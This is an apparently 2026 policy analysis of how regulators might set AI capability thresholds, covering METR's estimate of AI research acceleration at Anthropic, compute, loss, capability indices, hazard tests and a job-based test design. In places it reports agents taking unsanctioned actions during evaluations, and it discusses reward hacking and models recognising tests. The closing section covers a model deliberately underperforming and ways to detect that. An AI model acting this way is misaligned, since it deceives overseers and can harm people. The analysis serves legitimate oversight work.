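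METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but much of it became available only after the release, so a regulator who needed it to apply a threshold would have had no lead time.

Anthropic acknowledged on 10 February that determining that a model had not crossed the threshold had become more subjective than it would like. At the launch of Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response to a poor trigger, since writing a report is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Doing the same with an obligation such as stopping development would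 be harder to justify.

### The estimate just below two

When Anthropic published its next risk report in August, the threshold was already a doubling of the rate of progress. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction, and that its best task-based tests were saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace.

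The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures, and thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two.

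A measurement of 1.97 with wide uncertainty gives almost no reason to think the true value is below 2. But because the policy has a sharp cut-off, the company could still report that measurement as below the threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

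### How METR calculated 1.9

METR published a separate assessment of acceleration at Anthropic on the same day. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models.

The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

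Acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph in several ways, puts the later trend at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, so Anthropic's models gained in one year what would previously have taken them nearly two.

The data include models that Anthropic never released, dated by when most of its employees could use them. The results from public models alone could also be explained more simply, by a single jump from one unusually good model, Claude Mythos, after which the pace returned to normal. With the newer internal models included, a lasting change in pace fits the data better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7,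 in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

| What changes in the calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Uncertainty in each model's score (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| A jump at Mythos followed by a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.63 |

The range across methods is so wide partly because index points have no natural unit. To place models on one scale, an analyst has to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. If METR's main analysis had overstated the gaps between the hardest tasks by half, for example, the later gain would be about 19 points a year and the acceleration only about 1.3. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so there is little empirical basis for choosing among them.

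Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They based this partly on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, rather than on the index alone.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace meets Anthropic's threshold only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more at the start. One staff researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

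*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) offers a different explanation. The thread of short posts began in 2024 and was still in use when METR published its assessment. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later.

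Both explanations predict a steeper line from late 2025, so the published graph can't show which is right. METR accepts that factors other than AI influenced the start of the acceleration. The disagreement is about what has sustained it since, and the evidence Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for crediting AI.

The objection also shows that the policy does not specify whose earlier progress is the baseline. If it is Anthropic's own, the rate has roughly doubled. If it is the fastest by any developer, OpenAI's rate after 2024 might count, and Anthropic would be much further from doubling that. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is also less than a doubling, although METR also considers it possible that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

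Anthropic's rule counts the whole acceleration as long as a substantial part of it plausibly comes from automation. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, a rule that counted only AI's contribution would use a rate of about 1.7 and would not apply yet.

By early November, Anthropic had disclosed in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it, as she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Either reading is hard to call wrong, because the policy leaves the baseline and the method of measurement to Anthropic's judgement.

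### Faster research without replacing researchers

Cotra also worked out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in computing power, which has not sped up, so efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast, after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration.

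Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiment computing contribute equally:

Rate of efficiency gains = √(research labour × experiment computing)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate would take four times as much labour, and tripling it would take nine times as much. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, so sustaining the faster pace for months takes even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to make researchers about ten times as productive. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

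The two figures are close, but neither is strong evidence. The polls used emoji reactions, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Cotra's result depends on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of 50%, tripling the rate of efficiency gains would take only about five times as much labour.

Even a fivefold gain, though enormous, would not trigger the job-based part of Anthropic's threshold. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". So the rate of progress may have doubled while Anthropic still needed its researchers. This possibility, which METR had warned of in the spring, is the strongest evidence that a threshold based on replacing researchers would apply too late.

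A threshold based on the rate of progress also gives late warning, because it takes several new models to show that a trend has changed. Forecasts could help in principle, and Anthropic's policy allows the company to act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. But Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The delay also matters more as progress speeds up. If a security upgrade takes a year, a company moving at twice the old pace will have made two years' worth of progress by the time the upgrade is finished.

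### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Anthropic's policy suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter obligations. One way to build them would be to track which parts of a researcher's job AI has taken over. O*NET's task descriptions are too broad for this. Its closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks, and the first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe nearly everything an AI researcher does.

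Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The tasks come from earlier research and brainstorming. The fourth category, "Run", covers carrying out training runs and operating finished models. It divides into monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping the service to users reliable. Epoch AI split a task when AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It was especially careful to separate decisions that require research "taste", such as whether to scale up a promising training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be good at them.

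The authors rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly does the work |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising and approving |
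| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

This scale separates helping workers from replacing them, two effects that the usual exposure ratings often combine. A regulator could act before AI is able to replace a researcher, for example by requiring better internal monitoring once most tasks reach 3 and stronger security once most reach 4.

An average rating would be a poor trigger. Suppose that 54 of 60 tasks were rated 5 and the other six, which involved choosing what to study, were rated 1. The average would be 4.6, even though the company would still depend on people for every important decision. The steps on the scale also differ in importance. Moving from 3 to 4 changes who leads the work and might affect the pace of research far more than moving from 0 to 1.

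Epoch AI presents the list as a first attempt and calls the ratings quite subjective. Nobody yet knows which tasks AI would have to automate before progress sped up sharply, and some tasks may never need automating. For instance, people write memos to tell colleagues what they have found, but AI systems might share results in other ways. Future AI might also make progress by methods that look nothing like human research, and a list based on today's researchers would not include them.

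### Other measures of research automation

The task list could also make other evidence more precise. Epoch AI suggests asking researchers how much AI speeds up each task, which should be easier to answer than a question about a whole job. A company could also sort its internal records of AI use by task, to see whether researchers ask AI only to write code for experiments or also to choose which experiment to run next. After the February survey, METR suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency over time and how much is spent on each input to research. If AI were replacing researchers' labour, a growing share of the budget should go to computing instead of salaries. That share could also rise because chips became more expensive or a training run got larger, so an increase would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove automation.

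The figures that companies already publish mostly measure activity. At Anthropic, agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, but they could have spent many of those hours on experiments that produced no new knowledge. The share of code that Claude writes can approach 100% while people still decide what the code is for, and after that it cannot rise further even if AI takes over more of the work.

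Measures of who leads the research come closer to what a threshold needs. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on research automation and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. If Anthropic kept its definition of "leading" fixed and published the figure regularly, outsiders would have months of warning before full automation. The projection assumes that AI will take over the hardest decisions as steadily as it took over the easier ones. The underlying tests are also becoming less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in METR's evaluations of public models.

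## Job-based thresholds compared with compute, loss and hazard tests

No law on advanced AI uses a job-based threshold. The main ones use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A job-based threshold would have to improve on training compute, pretraining loss, capability indices and direct tests for dangerous abilities.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines a capability standard with a compute figure. A general-purpose model falls into a stricter category, "systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this standard once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an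 exception. The Commission can also put a model below the figure into the category, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. In effect, the compute figure determines whether the developer or the Commission has the burden of proof.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading developer. Outside the EU, it found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

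California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Illinois has also passed a law, and according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

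Compute is popular with legislators because a developer can work it out before training starts. For a standard language model, the usual approximation for the first stage of training is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. An auditor can check this total against records of how many chips ran and for how long, without testing the model.

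But compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this count includes reinforcement learning. The largest models may still have used more, so California's threshold may cover Anthropic's strongest systems for now. Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever crossing it.

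Fixed compute thresholds become outdated because training methods keep improving. If efficiency triples every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with a tenth of that in just over two years. The threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch. backslashN worries about the effect on international agreements, many of which are based on the assumption that inspectors need to monitor only the largest computing clusters.

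*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

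In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold in June. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations, provided they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense, but it doesn't specify how to measure those capabilities.

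In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models and could burden smaller developers. The revenue and spending tests in the June framework would exempt most smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later also showed that the gap between the threshold and most Claude models was less than tenfold.

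### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to measure what the training achieved instead of what went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by how well they predict text they have not seen. For a text of n tokens, the loss is:

Loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to token i when predicting it. OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904, and that of an unreleased model from November 2026 was 0.732. With natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from about 40% to 48%.

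Loss is useful as a warning because it has no obvious ceiling and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He suggests that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone.

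There may not be much time to agree. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer pace, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range about two and a half months after its November model.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. One is that it does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

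| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss can also fail to track capability for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

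Kaplan also thinks loss would be easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it winds down the first stage of training, or train on a slightly different objective, and get a worse loss without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the market doesn't discourage this. But in the comments on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) argues that most other plausible measures would be easier to distort, while accepting that deliberately sabotaging the score would be simple.

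Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic compared four models given the same later training. Scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan admits that this evidence is thin, because the largest model was also the best at detecting that it was being tested. Stronger base models also carry a risk, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down for a monitor to read.

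A shared loss limit would also require developers to measure loss in the same unit. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company's software splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other's into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60, on opposite sides of Pachocki's range. Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this, and OpenAI staff replied to Davidmanheim's point by saying that the adjustment was easy. Agreeing on the test text is harder, because outsiders can't rerun a test on OpenAI's private code, and developers can train on any sample that is made public.

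### Capability indices

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add, among other things, a capability index measured after training is complete. Epoch AI's index combined nearly 40 benchmarks when it began, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It relies on item response theory, which exam makers use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The formula is:

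Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The analyst has only the scores and looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit them all.

This lets testers compare models that never took the same test. In an invented example with *a* set to 1, models A and B score 50% and 88% on an easy benchmark, which puts B two units above A. Models B and C score 27% and 73% on a hard one, which puts C two units above B and therefore four above A. The formula also predicts that A would score about 5% on the hard benchmark, so a tester can check the scale by running A on it.

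The index can't run out of room as long as somebody keeps writing harder benchmarks, and a developer can calculate it before release. Anthropic gave an unreleased November model 186.3, about seven points more than Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan argues that an index is harder to game than loss, because a developer who wants a low score has to make a worse product or lie about the result. (It could also test with little effort, unless the rules specify elicitation.)

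Outsiders can check the score only if they have access to the benchmarks. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. An index also averages over strengths and weaknesses, which can hide differences between models. The two models that were roughly level on the index in November were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work.

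### Does a cut-off need equal units?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of warming. In item response theory, the distance between two scores depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, and other curves can fit the data just as well. Loss has real units, but they measure prediction, and nobody knows how they translate into ability.

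His best example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes were equal units of ability, that update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings and looks unremarkable.

Epoch AI agrees that the scale of its index is arbitrary, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but maintains that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Lewis suspects that some of this acceleration came from a wave of new reasoning benchmarks, which separated the new reasoning models more sharply than older tests would have, though he doesn't consider the evidence conclusive.

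A cut-off is still possible because it needs only the order of models, which Lewis thinks roughly survives. Squaring every score would move a threshold of 150 to 22,500, but the same models would be above it. Similarly, an exam can have a pass mark without assuming that a candidate who scores 80% knows twice as much as one who scores 40%.

The argument does undermine several additions that regulators might want. A rule that tightens obligations every ten points assumes that the step from 150 to 160 matters as much as the step from 180 to 190. A safety margin of five points could be wide in one part of the scale and negligible in another. Forecasts of when a model will reach the cut-off depend on the scale, and so does any threshold based on the rate of progress, such as Anthropic's. Order alone also can't show where the cut-off belongs, so a regulator needs a reference point outside the scale,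 such as the weakest model known to have passed a particular hazard test.

Job-based scores don't even rank models as reliably as Lewis's argument requires. If one model is better than another at long, rare tasks but worse at short, frequent ones, which model ranks higher can depend on how the tester weights the tasks.

### Testing for the hazard itself

A hazard test measures whether a model can help cause a specific harm, rather than its general ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The result is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

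Such trials need a lot of people. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 50 succeed with it. The difference is 14 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 28, so the model might barely help or might nearly quadruple their chances. Hacking is easier to test because a computer can check whether an attack worked, as with GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox.

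Hazard tests have to be run on a model that won't refuse the tasks. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time, not what someone who stole the model could do after removing them. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators may need versions with weaker safeguards, and would have to protect those versions accordingly. Hazard tests also can't be fully public, because publishing a detailed test of weapon-making would itself be dangerous.

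Hazard tests have an advantage over job-based tests because developers who try to lower a model's score are more likely to make it safer. For example, keeping virology out of the training data to lower the score on a biological hazard test probably makes the model safer, which is what the regulator wanted. Training a model to produce messy slides lowers its score on office work without making it any less dangerous.

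No measure does well on all five criteria. The entries below are judgements, and the one for job-based tests draws on the work samples and whole projects discussed earlier.

| Measure | Validity | Reliability | Lead time | Auditability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weak, and falling as methods improve | High once the counting rules are fixed | Longest; known before training | High, from chip records | Fair, though efficient training avoids it legitimately |
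| Pretraining loss | Misses gains from reinforcement learning | High on one text, low across companies | Long; known before reinforcement learning | Needs a secret shared text and access to the base model | Low; a worse loss costs little |
| Capability index | Good for broad ability, poor for narrow dangers | Fair; depends on benchmarks and elicitation | Some; known before release | High with public benchmarks, low with private ones | Fair; a low score hurts sales |
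| Job-based tests | Good for the work sampled, unproven for hazards | Fair; graders and set-ups differ | Some for work samples, little for whole jobs | Good only if an independent body holds the tasks | Low; formatting or omissions cut the score |
| Hazard tests | Best for the hazard tested, none for others | Good for hacking, poor for small human trials | Little, unless an easier test comes first | Limited by secrecy | Fair; a model can underperform, but removing the ability removes the danger |

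### General or specific triggers

People who favour specific triggers base them on particular harms. Anthropic's framework names four categories of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. On this view, an obligation to protect against biological attack should depend on what a model can do in biology, which its skill at bookkeeping does little to predict.

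The argument for general triggers is that a list of hazards covers only the dangers its writers anticipated. Pachocki warns that developers may not be testing for the abilities that come next. The UK's AI Security Institute gave a small example in July 2026, when it disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people 19 times in ten evaluation runs meant to measure capabilities. Broad competence at work may be a useful warning sign, because an agent that can complete a long project without help could also complete one that nobody authorised.

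The two sides are partly talking about different hazards. Building a working exploit may require only a narrow skill, whereas automated research and loss of control depend more on the long, independent work that whole-job tests measure. Research is also an occupation, so a hazard test for automated research, which is on Anthropic's list, is nearly the same as a job-based test.

How well job scores predict the other hazards is an empirical question, and the closest work on it is in forecasting. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well AI agents would do on later benchmarks, some of which first estimate a general score for each model. Apollo Research's summary of the project, published under the same title, shows forecasts for three benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The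 forecasts use a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons by users, then use that rating to predict its hacking score. Researchers have therefore treated general ability as a usable predictor of at least one hazard, but the rating reflects what users like in a chatbot, and the work involved no occupational tasks.

A proper study would give the same models both job-based tests and hazard tests. A high correlation would not be enough, because nearly any two scores that rise with each generation of models will correlate. It would be more informative to compare models released within a few months of each other and check whether those unusually good at office work are also unusually good at hacking. The sample should include models whose job and hazard scores may diverge, such as a model trained mainly on biology and a general model whose developer removed its biology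 knowledge.

Regulators would also need separate counts of false alarms and missed dangerous models. In a hypothetical group of 20 models, a hazard test would identify five as dangerous. A job-based cut-off flags nine models, including four of those five. If flagged models only have to take the hazard test, the five false alarms cost some money and cause a few weeks' delay. If developers have to halt development, the false alarms are very expensive. In both cases the fifth dangerous model goes unexamined, and if it is the specialist biology model, a lower cut-off on office work would probably not have caught it.

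## How to build and audit a job-based threshold

Suppose a regulator wants early notice of AI systems that can do long, skilled tasks without supervision, because such systems might automate AI research or run a large unauthorised operation. Once a model reaches the regulator's threshold, outsiders must test it for hazards and its developer must protect it from well-equipped thieves. The threshold below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented except those from a named study.

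### An illustrative trigger

A panel of specialists in AI, security and biology first lists the occupations whose work is relevant to the danger. The list would include software developers and information security analysts, but also project managers and purchasing agents, since a large operation needs people who can plan and buy things. The panel ignores the size of an occupation, whereas GDPval chose occupations by their total wages. The regulator draws 40 occupations from the list at random and keeps the draw secret so that AI developers can't prepare for those 40.

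The tester then draws five non-physical tasks from each occupation, or 200 in all. This draw should also be random, because experts who picked the tasks would probably favour work that is easy to grade. Tasks that take up more of the working week should have a higher chance of selection. O*NET lists tasks but not the hours workers spend on them, so the regulator would have to survey workers.

Experienced workers turn each task statement into a complete assignment. A security analyst's task of reporting on a suspected break-in might become 40 log files, most of them irrelevant, two emails that contradict each other, and a request for a two-page account for managers. The workers also make a practice version with different files, which developers are allowed to see.

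Two other professionals do each assignment without AI. One result serves as the expert's work, which graders compare with the AI system's. The tester gives graders the other result as if an AI system had produced it, to show what a competent person scores under the same rules. That score will be well above 50% if graders often call two results equally good. At GDPval's average of 404 minutes per task, the 400 pieces of work would take about 2,700 hours and cost about $270,000 at $100 an hour. The tester can reuse them for every model.

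The AI system works alone, with nobody to answer its questions. It gets the professionals' files, ordinary office software, a day of running time and one attempt. The rule has to specify these conditions because the software around a model, its harness, affects the result. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

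Three graders from the occupation compare the system's work with the expert's without knowing which is which. An assistant first puts both into the same plain format, so that style reveals less about who produced each and a developer can't benefit from untidy slides. The system passes a task if two or more graders judge its work at least as good as the expert's.

If each grader errs independently 18% of the time, roughly the rate that GDPval's agreement figures imply, the majority vote of three graders will be wrong on about 9% of tasks. These errors cancel out at a true score of 50% but pull other scores towards it, so a model that truly matched the expert on 35% of tasks would score about 38%.

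The final score is the share of tasks passed, which is the simplest way to combine results. The cut-off is 50%. A public body runs the test and declares the result.

### What a score of 55% can show

Suppose a model passes 110 of the 200 tasks, or 55%. A different draw of tasks would have given a somewhat different score. If the tasks were independent of one another, the 95% margin of error would be:

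Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 7 points

Here p is the score and n is the number of tasks. The true score could be anywhere from about 48% to 62%, so even this optimistic calculation doesn't show that it is above 50%.

The real margin is wider because tasks from one occupation resemble each other. A model that does well on one of an analyst's tasks will probably do well on the other four, so a fifth task from the same job adds less information than a task from a new one. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

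Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

Here m is the number of tasks per occupation, and ρ is the correlation between results within an occupation. The value of 0.3 for ρ is a guess that a pilot study would have to replace. With a design effect of 2.2, the 200 tasks provide as much information as 91 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √2.2 to about 10 points, so the true score could be between 45% and 65%.

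Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 845 tasks, assuming a true score of 50%, where the margin is widest. At five tasks per occupation, that means 169 occupations, and there may not be that many relevant to the danger. Writing more tasks for the original 40 occupations would help much less. With 21 tasks for each, the total would reach 840, but the design effect would rise to 7 and the margin would still be about 9 points.

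A regulator could instead name the 40 occupations in the rule and treat them as the full list rather than a sample. Differences between occupations would then no longer add to the sampling error, and the margin of error for 200 tasks would fall to about 6 points. But developers would know which 40 occupations to prepare for or neglect, and the score would apply only to those occupations.

### Who has to prove it

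Because the test can't settle whether a model at 55% is above the cut-off, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

| Rule | When the obligation applies | Outcome at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show that the model is above 50% | At scores above about 60% | No obligation |
| The score decides by itself | At scores of 50% or more | Obligation applies |
| The developer must show that the model is below 50% | At scores above about 40% | Obligation applies |

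If scores rise by 2.5 points a month, successive models take eight months to go from 40% to 60%, so the choice between the first rule and the last can delay an obligation by eight months. With 845 tasks, the disputed range would shrink to 45% to 55%, and the possible delay would fall to four months.

The burden of proof also affects which test a developer wants. If the regulator has to prove that a model is above the cut-off, the developer benefits from a small, noisy test. If the developer has to prove that its model is below the cut-off, it will want more tasks and may be willing to pay for them.

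If a threshold triggers only modest obligations, such as hazard tests and better security, it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU does with its contestable presumption based on compute. Halting a training run is a much heavier obligation, so a regulator should need firmer evidence before ordering it.

The audit also has to count every test result. A model whose true score is 50% has about a 2.5% chance of scoring below 40% on one test. If its developer could run ten tests with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, the chance would be about 22%.

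### Setting the warning line

If scores rise by 10 points in four months and safeguards take six months to build, a developer that starts work when its model scores 50% will finish when its newest model scores about 65%. To have the safeguards ready at 50%, it has to start 15 points lower:

Warning line = cut-off − monthly rise × months needed = 50 − 2.5 × 6 = 35%

The warning line also has to allow for the time testing takes. If the tester runs the test every three months and needs a month to grade it, a model could be past the line for four months before anyone knows. Allowing for this delay lowers the warning line to 25%. Outside verdicts already take longer than a month in some cases. In November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. If the developer must prove that its model is below the 25% line, it would have to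 start work when the measured score is only about 17%.

The monthly rise is the least certain number. In MIT FutureTech's study of office tasks, success rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year, so a six-month margin would be 4 or 5 points. The best published score on GDPval rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months, a pace that would require a six-month margin of 32 points. Percentage scores also tend to rise slowly near zero and faster around 50%, so a pace measured on early models could make the margin too small. A regulator could start from the fastest rise on record for similar tests and revise the line after each round.

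### How the trigger could fail

Developers could train their models on the test assignments. Keeping the assignments secret prevents this only if the developer can't record them during testing. To prevent recording, the developer could send the model to a secure site, though it might worry about the model being stolen, or the tester could use locked-down machines inside the company. Replacing assignments regularly also helps, and a much higher score on old assignments than on new ones would suggest a leak. But with 100 of each, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance, even before correcting for grouping among the assignments.

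Weak elicitation would produce a low score for a capable model. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its harness, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version alongside the final one. METR (2026) still found that its measurement of the model on software tasks depended heavily on its own analytical choices. To reduce the risk of weak elicitation, the developer and an independent team could each tune a set-up on the practice assignments, and the tester would then run the better one on the secret test once. Running many set-ups on the secret test and keeping the best result would inflate the score through luck. This procedure roughly doubles the number of assignments to write and takes skilled staff several weeks. A better set-up might still exist, so the tester would have to repeat the test when tools improve.

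A developer, or the model itself, could also produce a low score deliberately. Investigators can compare the score with other evidence of the model's ability, such as records of what staff use it for. They can read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. They can also train it briefly on the practice assignments, since an implausibly large jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. These checks require deep access to the company's systems, and they can raise suspicion more easily than they can clear a model. Penalties for executives who sign false statements would help deter cheating by the developer, but not by the model.

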